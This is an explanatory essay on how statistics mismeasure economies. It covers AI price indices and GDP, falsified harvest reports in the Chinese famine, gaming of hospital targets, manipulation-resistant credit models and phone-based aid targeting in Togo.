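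The household still has 180 dollars, which it might spend on restaurant meals. With the link, it consumes 380 dollars' worth of services at the old prices. Without the link, it still appears to consume 200 dollars' worth, and the statistics omit the whole gain.

But the two services may not be the same. An accountant might notice a deduction the client never thought to mention, or deal with the tax office's letters afterwards. If the AI's tax return is only half as good, 20 dollars buys half the old service, so the index should fall to 0.2 and real output is 100. Whether recorded output holds steady or halves therefore depends on how someone judges the quality. Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that falling prices can distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

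### How fast are AI prices falling?

Price indices matter even more for measuring the output of AI itself. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year from 100 to 200. If prices were flat, real output only doubled. If prices fell 50-fold, the second year's output would have cost 10,000 at the old prices, so real output grew 100-fold.

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Depending on the test and score, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

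These figures describe a bargain hunter who wants last year's performance as cheaply as possible. A national statistician has to price everything on sale, including the newest and most expensive models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, does this with about 21,000 posted prices, many of them recovered from archived web pages. The usual official method, a matched-model index, follows the price of each existing model from month to month. But an AI company rarely cuts the price of an old model by much. It releases a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index misses the improvement. Zhu therefore also estimates

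$$\log p_{e,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{e,t}$$

Here *p* is the price of model *e* in month *t*, and θ is that model's capability, estimated from many benchmarks together. β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and ε is the error. The month effect δ shows how the price of a given level of capability changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7 percent a year and the capability-adjusted index by about 40 percent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from better models. The table shows what each estimate would imply if spending doubled in a year.

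| Price change over the year | Growth in real output |
|---|---|
| None per completed task (assumed) | 2-fold |
| 7% fall (Zhu, existing models) | 2.1-fold |
| 40% fall (Zhu, adjusted for capability) | 3.3-fold |
| 9-fold fall (Epoch AI, slowest) | 18-fold |
| 40-fold fall (Epoch AI, GPT-4 level in science) | 80-fold |
| 900-fold fall (Epoch AI, fastest) | 1,800-fold |

Some of the spread comes from different periods and different questions, but Zhu's own estimate is also uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 10 to 59 percent a year, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Companies may have trained models on some of the benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated decline slowed to about 29 percent a year, with an interval that included no decline. A price index depends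 on how much better one model is than the next, which a ranking doesn't show. The index also uses list prices, so it would miss any change in the discounts that large customers negotiate.

Customers care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, and newer models often generate far more tokens per problem. If tokens become 50 times cheaper and a task takes 50 times as many, the task costs the same. Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task had risen or fallen. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to earlier months, and the paper withdraws a per-task result from its first version. A flat price per task is therefore an assumption, and other researchers do find a fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of a given benchmark result drops five- to tenfold a year, and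 a later Epoch AI report that Zhu cites puts the fall at about thirteenfold.

Estimates of the AI economy depend heavily on the choice of price index. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by more than 2,000 percent. These figures imply that prices fell by nearly 90 percent a year. With Zhu's 40 percent fall instead, the same growth in spending would imply output growth of about 300 percent.

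A mistaken AI price index does not always distort GDP. If a car maker uses an AI service, the index understates both the AI company's output and the car maker's inputs, and the two errors cancel. They don't cancel when households, governments or foreign customers buy the service, or when a company records it as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, assumes that a large share of AI services currently goes to such final uses, but its authors know of no data on the exact split.

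### From 92 percent of growth to "basically zero"

Information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, Fortune (2025) reported. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 percent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. But Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

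Much of the disagreement is about imports. Suppose an American company installs a server for 100 dollars, 80 of which went to factories abroad. Investment rises by 100 dollars, statisticians subtract 80 for imports, and GDP rises by 20. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure includes, so it doesn't mean that the imports reduce American production.

Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment, after subtracting imports, made up about 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025. In the first quarter, subtracting imports cut its contribution from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. According to Soto and colleagues, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related spending added about 0.75 points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but net imports of computers and parts took away 0.61, leaving 0.14. In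 the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1 percent growth.

Analysts also disagree about what to count as AI. The national accounts have no separate category for it, and the broad category of information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, ING economist Knightley (2026) tried several definitions for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Under the broadest, AI accounted for 50 percent of growth. Counting only computers, software and data centres reduced the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports reduced it to 36 percent. Knightley settled on an estimate of about a third.

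A fifth to a third seems a reasonable range for the net contribution of technology investment, though it varies widely between quarters. Some of that variation may come from timing, because a company can import servers months before it installs them. Even the net figures don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Companies might have spent the money on something else, and Knightley notes that other business investment fell for six quarters running during the boom.

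The investment figures also exclude sales of AI services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated value added by industry and found that technology accounted for about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. That figure covers the whole technology sector, so it probably overstates AI's contribution. Other errors may understate it. Accountants could record servers as supplies instead of investment, and some of the profit that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad may never be counted as an American export.

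### Software and data that firms make for themselves

National accountants count software that a firm writes for its own use as investment. Such software has no market price, so they value it at what it cost to make, mostly programmers' pay. Suppose a program used to take $100,000 of programmers' time and now takes $10,000 of their time plus $10,000 of AI. The firm has the same program, but recorded investment drops by 80 percent. If the price index follows programmers' wages, real investment falls by 80 percent as well.

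Until recently, the international standard ignored most of the value of the data that firms collect for themselves. The 2025 System of National Accounts, which the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted that March, recommends treating such data and databases as assets, like machinery. According to IMF slides on the update, the digital record of an event, such as a customer walking into a shop, can be an asset if its owner uses it in production for more than a year, but the event itself is not. The new standard treats AI systems as a type of software and encourages countries to show them separately. Those figures would eventually show some of the AI investment that the accounts do not yet list separately, but they would not cover AI that firms rent by the token.

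BEA has tried applying the rule to data. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón estimates that counting own-account data would have raised measured US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024. A companion paper, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, finds that counting this data would raise the contribution of information technology capital to growth by about a third. The second effect looks larger because it is relative to that contribution, which was only a modest part of growth.

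### Free services and Coyle's proposals

If a household does its tax return with a free chatbot, it pays nothing and GDP records no tax return. The same thing happens in Pigou's example of a man who marries his housekeeper, whose work is then unpaid and drops out of national income. Free use of AI seems to be common. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI as of August 2025, while Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2 or 3 percent of households pay for it. Employers pay for some of the other users' subscriptions.

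One way to value free services is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give them up. In a 2019 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American wanted about 17,500 dollars to go without search engines for a year. Such answers are hard to add to GDP because they measure the total benefit to the user, while GDP values things at their market price. Tap water, for example, is counted in GDP at its price, even though people would demand a vast sum to give it up.

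The economist Diane Coyle has argued that digital tools move work out of the market and into the home, for example when people book their own flights instead of paying a travel agent. She proposes measuring how people spend their time. If a household replaces its accountant with a chatbot and its tax return takes five hours instead of two, it has saved money by doing three more hours of unpaid work. If the return takes ten minutes with the chatbot, the household has saved both money and time. GDP doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a time-use survey could.

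In *The Measure of Progress* (2025), Diane Coyle also argues for accounts of a country's wealth that include its natural resources and its people's skills and health. These would show whether a country was growing by depleting wealth it will need later, as the German foresters did with their soil. Her first proposal, to account for how people use their time, is practical because time-use surveys already exist, although an hour saved is worth little to someone who enjoyed the task. Wealth accounts are harder because nobody trades most of a country's skills or ecosystems, so any price for them is disputable.

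### Who receives the income

The best-developed of these alternatives measures how output is divided between labour and capital. BLS publishes labour's share of output in American business every quarter. That share fell by roughly six percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before companies used chatbots, so a further decline would not prove that AI caused it.

Labour's measured share also depends on debatable choices. A self-employed plumber's earnings pay for both her work and her van, and BLS has to split them by assumption. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) traced about a third of the decline they studied to how BLS made this split. Expanding the list of assets also lowers labour's share. If wages are 60 out of an output of 100, and statisticians start counting data worth 5 that firms make for themselves, output becomes 105 and labour's share falls to 57 percent, though wages haven't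 changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) argued that an earlier change of this kind, counting software and research as investment, explains the entire decline in the American labour share.

AI hardware also complicates the accounts because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. GDP is a gross measure, so it does not subtract the cost of replacing old equipment. A data centre that earns 50 while its servers lose 40 in value adds 50 to gross capital income but only 10 to what its owners can spend. Labour's share of net output, which statisticians can calculate from existing accounts, avoids this distortion.

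The labour share doesn't show who owns the capital, and automation would threaten ordinary households less if pension funds held most of it. Distributional accounts already cover ownership by dividing national income or wealth among households. BEA publishes the distribution of personal income, and the Federal Reserve publishes the distribution of wealth. Knightley cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top fifth of households by income hold 72 percent of wealth and the bottom three-fifths hold 15 percent. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2018) divided all national income among households and found a large rise in the share of the top 1 percent since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter found a much smaller rise, mainly because they made different assumptions about income that does not appear on tax returns.

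A government can therefore use statistics it already has to find out whether pay is keeping up with output, or whether gains are going to a few owners. It would have more trouble finding out how much of any change is due to AI. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the largest cloud companies do not report their AI revenue separately, and that several leading AI developers are private firms that do not publish their finances. These companies also hold the records of what customers paid and which tasks those customers automated.

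## Grain reports and growth figures in China

Official statistics can also be wrong because the people who supply the figures gain by changing them. At the end of 1958, China's government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, about double the previous year's. The real harvest was around 200 million. The government kept increasing the amount of grain it took from the villages, and between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

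### How the harvest doubled on paper

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. The party merged farms into large communes, banned private stores of grain and fed villagers in communal kitchens. In August its leaders forecast a harvest 60 to 90 percent larger than in 1957. Provincial officials tried to outdo one another, and communes announced plots with record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In September the *People's Daily* reported that a plot of a fifteenth of a hectare in Huanjiang, in the southern region of Guangxi, had yielded 65 tonnes of rice, more than fifty times a good yield today. Villagers had dug up nearly ripe rice from other fields and packed it into that plot.

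Honest reporting was dangerous. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how a purge in 1957 sent many able officials to re-education, which left fewer statisticians to forecast the harvest. In Henan province, the party secretary Wu Zhipu claimed a 1958 harvest 60 percent larger than the real one, and villagers who knew better could not safely correct him.

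| Harvest | Announced at the time | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 million tonnes, cut to 250 million in August 1959 | 200 million tonnes |
| 1959 | 270 million tonnes | 170 million tonnes |

The later figures also come from the Chinese government, but it published them after Mao's death, when it had less reason to make his policies look successful. According to these figures, the state took about 67 million tonnes of grain from the 1959 harvest, which was a quarter of the harvest it had announced but 40 percent of the real one. After it sold some of the grain back to the countryside, it kept nearly 30 percent of the real harvest. When villages fell short of their quotas, officials often concluded that peasants were hiding grain and searched for it.

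In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the other leaders about the situation. Mao dismissed him, and the government ignored his warning when it procured grain that autumn. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves, and by importing more grain than it exported.

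The demographer Ansley Coale put the deaths at 16.5 million, the demographer Judith Banister at 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at 45 million. Any such estimate requires judging how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died anyway.

### Quotas set before the harvest

Meng and colleagues attribute the famine more to a procurement system that could not adjust to a bad harvest than to false reports. The central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating and let peasants punish them, which encouraged the view that false reports were the cause.

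They estimate that after procurement the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each person 2,329 calories a day. They put the average need at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 for survival. The survival figure looks low, and other researchers' estimates of the food supply are smaller. But even a lower estimate that they cite, 1,820 calories for the country as a whole, is well above starvation level. Some places must therefore have kept far less than others.

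The government set each region's grain quota in advance, taking past output and subtracting an allowance for food and seed. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice they based the quota on output from two or more years earlier. About seven men on a Standing Committee made nearly all the decisions, and Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

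Suppose two provinces with equal populations each need 100 units of grain to work normally and 75 to survive. The government expects their usual harvests and leaves each 100. Both harvests then fall by 15 percent, as output per person did across China in 1959.

| | Productive province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
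| Left for villagers | 70 | 82 |

The average left is 76, enough for everyone to survive, but people in the productive province starve even though nobody in this example has lied. If the productive province had exaggerated by 10 units and the government had raised its quota to match, its villagers would have kept only 60.

Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. In normal years, death rates had no clear relation to a province's grain output per person. During the famine, provinces that grew more grain per person had more deaths. Because the reported harvests were suspect, the researchers estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using the 1990 census to count survivors from each birth year, a count that officials in 1959 could not have falsified.

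In a rough calculation, they attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to the quota system. They cite Kung and Chen (2011), who attribute about 16 percent to politically radical provincial leaders who collected more grain. Inflated reports may have contributed to both, because procurement rose quickly in the years before the famine. But that rise could also mean Beijing was learning more about what each region could produce. Either way, an accurate report in the autumn of 1959 would have saved lives only if the leaders had been able and willing to cut the quotas.

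### Goodhart's law and the cost of lying

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes his law as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about a figure that stops tracking what it used to track, and Campbell's adds that the activity behind the figure may suffer as well.

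A simple model shows how the size of a lie depends on the incentives. An official harvests *h* and reports *h* + *m*. His superiors reward him with *w* for each unit he reports. Falsification costs him (*c*/2)*m*², because a bigger lie is harder to hide. He chooses *m* to maximize

$$w(h+m) - \frac{c}{2}m^2$$

Each further unit of exaggeration gains him *w* and loses him *cm*, so he exaggerates up to the point where the two are equal, *m* = *w*/*c*. The exaggeration doubles if the reward doubles, and it doesn't depend on the size of the real harvest.

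If every official has the same *c*, all the reports are too high by the same amount. Their ranking stays correct, and a government that knows *w* and *c* can subtract the exaggeration. A government that doesn't know them will still take too much grain. But some officials can exaggerate more easily than others. If *w* is 12, an official who harvests 105 and has a *c* of 4 reports 108. A rival with friends in the inspectorate, who harvests 100 and has a *c* of 1, reports 112 and gets the promotion.

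Now take many officials whose cost of lying is unrelated to their harvests. The share of the variation in their reports that comes from real harvests is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(1/c)}$$

If the standard deviation is 10 for harvests and 0.5 for 1/*c*, a reward of 10 leaves this share at 80 percent. A reward of 40 cuts it to 20 percent, and most of the variation in reports then comes from differences in how easy officials find it to lie.

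A high figure can also hurt the person who reports it. Chinese village leaders had often underreported their harvests to keep more grain. Soviet factory managers limited their output because planners used it to set the next year's target. The economist Alec Nove observed in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would exceed his plan by 5 percent but never by 25. In China that year, the hope of praise and the fear of a purge evidently influenced officials more than the prospect of a higher quota.

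### Waiting times in English hospitals

An official can also raise a figure without lying, by shifting effort to whatever the figure measures. From 2001 the English Department of Health gave health service organizations up to three stars, based largely on waiting times. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", the department published the ratings and managers with poor results risked dismissal.

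Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 percent. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked.

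Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Patients' faulty memories probably don't account for the whole 19-point gap.

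Other hospitals met their targets honestly but harmed patients in the process. One eye department kept waits short for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Some hospitals made ambulances queue outside until staff were confident they could see the patients within four hours.

An audit of the records would catch the altered ambulance times, but the eye department's figures were presumably accurate. For problems like the eye department's, Bevan and Hood recommend unpredictable inspections and targets whose exact details managers don't know in advance. They do not expect either to end gaming altogether.

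During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported grain that did not exist. They also moved farm workers into steelmaking and other industrial projects that Beijing wanted, which reduced the real harvest.

### Checking growth from space

In recent decades, GDP growth has mattered more than any other figure for a Chinese official's career. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made". He said he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

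China's statistics bureau knows that provinces exaggerate, and it has adjusted their totals downwards. This amounts to subtracting *m*, which works only if the bureau knows how large *m* is. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019), relying partly on tax records, argued that local exaggeration grew after 2008 while the adjustment did not. They estimated that official growth was nearly 2 percentage points a year too high. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), however, used satellite measurements of night-time light and concluded that official growth might be too low.

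Satellite readings of light at night are an attractive check on reported growth because local officials can't alter them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares these readings with reported GDP. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Suppose 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 percent more in autocracies. If light responds to real growth in the same way in both, the autocracies are overstating their growth by a third. Martinez estimates that they overstate it by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

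However, Roger (2018) found in *Blinded by the Light?* that the relationship between light and growth varies substantially between countries, which is a problem for studies that assume a single one. For example, one country may grow by building brightly lit suburbs and another by selling software. In a draft of his paper, Martinez reported that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification could not explain the gap between autocracies and democracies.

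His evidence on timing is more persuasive. The gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. At such times a government has more to gain or less to lose from reporting high growth, but there is no obvious reason for the country's lighting to change, so the overstatement is probably real. But 35 percent is an average over many countries, and using it to correct any single country's figures, including China's, would be a mistake.

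### Paying people to fool an app

A machine-learning model learns from examples to predict one thing, such as income, from others, such as phone use. It can combine a thousand details, but people who want a loan or a benefit can still skew its predictions by changing their behaviour once they learn what helps them qualify.

People already manipulate simpler scores. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to report 16 percent fewer in a later survey. In another study it cites, from Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a programme, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget.

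The three researchers then ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya. They built an app resembling those that lenders use to set credit limits. It recorded when people called, texted and used other apps, but not what they said. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their habits, so the researchers could see their normal behaviour. In others the app offered randomly assigned payments for changing one habit, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The responses showed how hard each habit was to fake. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the formula it used.

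Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only half a person. People also differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. In the grain model, rankings are unreliable because of such differences in *c*.

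Suppose the app's formula gives a habit *x* a weight of β. Person *i* will then raise *x* by β/*c*<sub>i</sub>, just as the official exaggerated his harvest by *w*/*c*. A standard method ignores this and fits the formula to normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_i \left[y_i - \beta_0 - \beta\left(x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right]^2$$

where *y* is the person's true income and β<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The term β/*c*<sub>i</sub> makes the method rely less on habits that people can change cheaply. When participants knew the formula, predictions from standard methods became 23 percent worse on average, while those from the new method became about 8 percent worse.

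Companies usually keep the formula secret and retrain the model as people adapt. In a simulation designed to show the weakness of this approach, a retrained model was still slightly less accurate than the new method after 1,000 rounds. A government that has to explain its decisions can't rely on secrecy, so it may be reasonable to accept a loss of 8 percent for the sake of openness.

The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about finding the poor, because even when people behaved normally, the model explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. The payments were small and each challenge lasted less than a week, so people who stood to gain a year of benefits would have more reason and more time to look for easier tricks. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking focus groups for the best tricks and discussing ways to change phone habits with every participant.

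Forecasts based on measures that are hard to fake can also be wrong. Beijing could have forecast the 1959 harvest from rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population, without relying on provincial secretaries' reports. The formula that Meng and colleagues built from such data explains 93 percent of the variation in provincial harvests outside the Great Leap Forward. But the harvest fell in 1959 partly because officials had moved workers off the land and those who remained had little reason to work hard. Weather data do not capture either change, so the formula would probably have predicted too much grain.

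## Poverty maps from satellites and phone records in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used satellite images to find its poorest districts and phone records to decide who in those districts would receive emergency cash. It had no list of poor households. The last census, in 2011, did not ask about income or wealth, and later surveys covered only a small fraction of the population.

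The Novissi programme ("solidarity" in the Ewé language) began in April 2020, soon after a lockdown stopped many people from working. At first it relied on the voter roll, which listed the homes and occupations of 3.6 million people. Informal workers around the capital, Lomé, could register by dialling a code on any mobile phone, and about 510,000 people received $20 to $22.50 a month through their phones. The government then worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, to pay about 60,000 of the rural poor. The voter roll did not show who was poorest. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe and evaluate their own method for targeting aid in this rural phase.

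### From phone calls to a poverty score

Researchers had already shown that phone records and satellite images can both be used to estimate poverty. In a 2015 paper, Joshua Blumenstock, Gabriel Cadamuro and Robert On trained a model on the call records of 856 phone subscribers they had interviewed in Rwanda, then used it to estimate the wealth of 1.5 million others. In 2016 Neal Jean and colleagues did something similar with satellite images of five African countries. They had too few surveyed villages to train an image model from scratch, so they first trained it to predict night-time light from daytime images, a task with plentiful examples. They then used the visual features it had learned, such as patterns of roads and buildings, to predict wealth.

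The team started with an existing map that gave the relative wealth of each 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The map came from a model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries. The team averaged these values within each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative districts, weighting each square by its population. The government chose the 100 poorest cantons.

Ranking people within those cantons took five steps.

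1. **Survey.** In September 2020 interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons. About 35 percent completed the interview, which left 8,915 usable responses. The team estimated each person's daily consumption with a proxy means test, a formula based on 12 easily observed facts about a household, such as what it owns.
2. **Features.** Togo's two phone companies supplied records of who had called or texted whom, when and through which tower, along with data use and mobile payments. The records did not include what people said. Software turned each subscriber's history into roughly a thousand numbers, such as how many different people they had contacted.
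3. **Training.** A program fitted a long series of small decision trees to the surveyed subscribers, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
4. **Prediction.** The trained model estimated the consumption of every other subscriber from phone records alone.
5. **Cut-off.** The budget covered about 29 percent of registrants, so the programme paid those with the lowest scores.

The scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey-based estimates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A model that used only the locations of people's calls reached 0.35. Much of a person's score therefore reflected where they lived.

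### How many of the poorest it reached

Aiken and colleagues compared methods by their exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 percent whom a method would wrongly exclude. They also simulated a nationwide programme using an in-person survey of household consumption from 2018 and 2019.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
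| Informal workers first (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest of 40 prefectures first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupation, farm workers, first | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test with a complete register | no data | 37% |

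Among 1,000 subscribers in the rural programme, 290 would be in the poorest group. If the programme used the phone model to choose recipients, it would pay 136 of them and miss 154, and the money would go instead to 154 people who were less poor. Many of these recipients would still be poor, because about three-quarters of the people in the phone survey fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

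The phone model did better than the geographic methods, although the rural comparison put the satellite map at a disadvantage. The government had already used the map to select 100 cantons that all looked poor, so the map could distinguish little among them. In the nationwide simulation, the phone model's lead over targeting the poorest cantons was only two points, and a rule that favoured farm workers did better than the phone model. A complete register would have done much better, but it would still have missed 37 percent of the poorest. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes a formula that has had no time to go out of date.

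For the rural programme, the team measured error against the proxy means test because actual consumption is hard to measure by phone. The test explains only 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationwide. When the researchers used the test as the standard in the nationwide simulation, every method looked more accurate, but the phone model improved only slightly more than the others. So the true exclusion error in the rural programme was probably above 53 percent, but the comparison between methods is more reliable.

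The government could also have divided its budget of about $4 million equally among the 154,238 registrants, giving each $26. The team calculated that every targeting method would do more good than this equal payment if the programme chose the right number of recipients. In this calculation, the team gave far more weight to an extra dollar for the very poor and left out the cost of targeting.

### People without phones

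These error rates cover only people with phones. In the 2018–19 survey, half of rural adults owned one (71 percent of men but only 33 percent of women). Ownership had probably risen by late 2020, and people with their own SIM card could register on someone else's phone. But households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did. The phone records therefore left out many of the poorest people, whom the programme was most meant to reach.

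The researchers found that the model did not wrongly reject women more often than men. They compared only heads of household who already appeared in the phone records, so the comparison could not detect the much larger gap between men and women in who had a phone.

Other people dropped out before the model could score them. Only about 40 percent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up. Of those who tried, 72 percent succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27 percent of registrations came from SIM cards that had made no calls and sent no texts in the preceding months, so the model had no data to score. Some people may have bought a new card to apply. These groups overlap, so multiplying the percentages would overstate the total loss.

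### Why the poorest look less poor

Models of this kind also make people and places look more alike than they are. Suppose villages have an average wealth score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a model is calibrated, meaning that villages it puts at 40 really do average 40. Each true score *y* is then the prediction *ŷ* plus an error unrelated to it, so the variance of the true scores is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors. If the model explains a share *R*² of the true variance,

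$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat{y}) = \sqrt{R^2} \times \mathrm{sd}(y)$$

With an *R*² of 0.4, the predictions have only 63 percent of the true spread, or 6.3 points instead of 10. The poorest villages move even closer to the average. A village whose true score is 30 gets a prediction of 42 on average, because the model recovers only 40 percent of its distance from 50. This happens because predictions close to the average keep the typical error small when the evidence is weak.

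This makes a map unreliable for counting the poor. Multiplying every prediction's distance from the average by 2.5 would, on average, return the village with a true score of 30 to 30, but it would also magnify the errors. If scores follow a bell curve and the poverty line is 40, the shares below the line are as follows.

| | Standard deviation | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 10 | 16% |
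| Predictions | 6.3 | 6% |
| Predictions stretched by 2.5 | 15.8 | 26% |

Shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change their order, so shrinkage alone would not have changed who received Novissi's money. It does affect estimates of whether aid works. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained an image model on surveys from 30 African countries. The model explained about 75 percent of the variation in wealth, but its predictions differed by only 0.79 points for each point of true difference. A project that raised wealth by 10 points would therefore appear to raise it by 7.9.

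They tested two corrections that don't need a new survey. One measures the shrinkage on surveyed villages held back from training and divides by it. The other also accounts for how densely predictions cluster around each value. In simulations, raw predictions recovered about 54 percent of a programme's true effect, and both corrections recovered nearly all of it. An earlier method, which penalizes shrinkage during training, almost eliminated the shrinkage in the African data but reduced the variation explained to between 67 and 70 percent.

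The corrections assume that a project does not change the model's errors. But a model trained on data in which richer places have roads may predict more wealth after an aid agency builds one, even if nobody nearby has become richer, and rescaling the predictions would not reveal the mistake.

### Poverty in towns and in the countryside

Satellite models can easily distinguish towns from villages, and much of their accuracy comes from this. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested maps of ten countries. Across whole countries, the rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83. When urban and rural areas were assessed separately, the correlation was substantially lower for at least one of them in every country.

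The three researchers then simulated aid for the poorest fifth of places. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they should have. Shrinkage explains much of this, because it makes poor villages look richer and towns look poorer. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urban life there, and the models seem to have failed to identify poor people in built-up places. Correcting the average prediction for each type of area often improved the allocation, but worsened it in those two countries. The correction also required an accurate record of which places were urban, and using satellite images to fill in that record brought little benefit.

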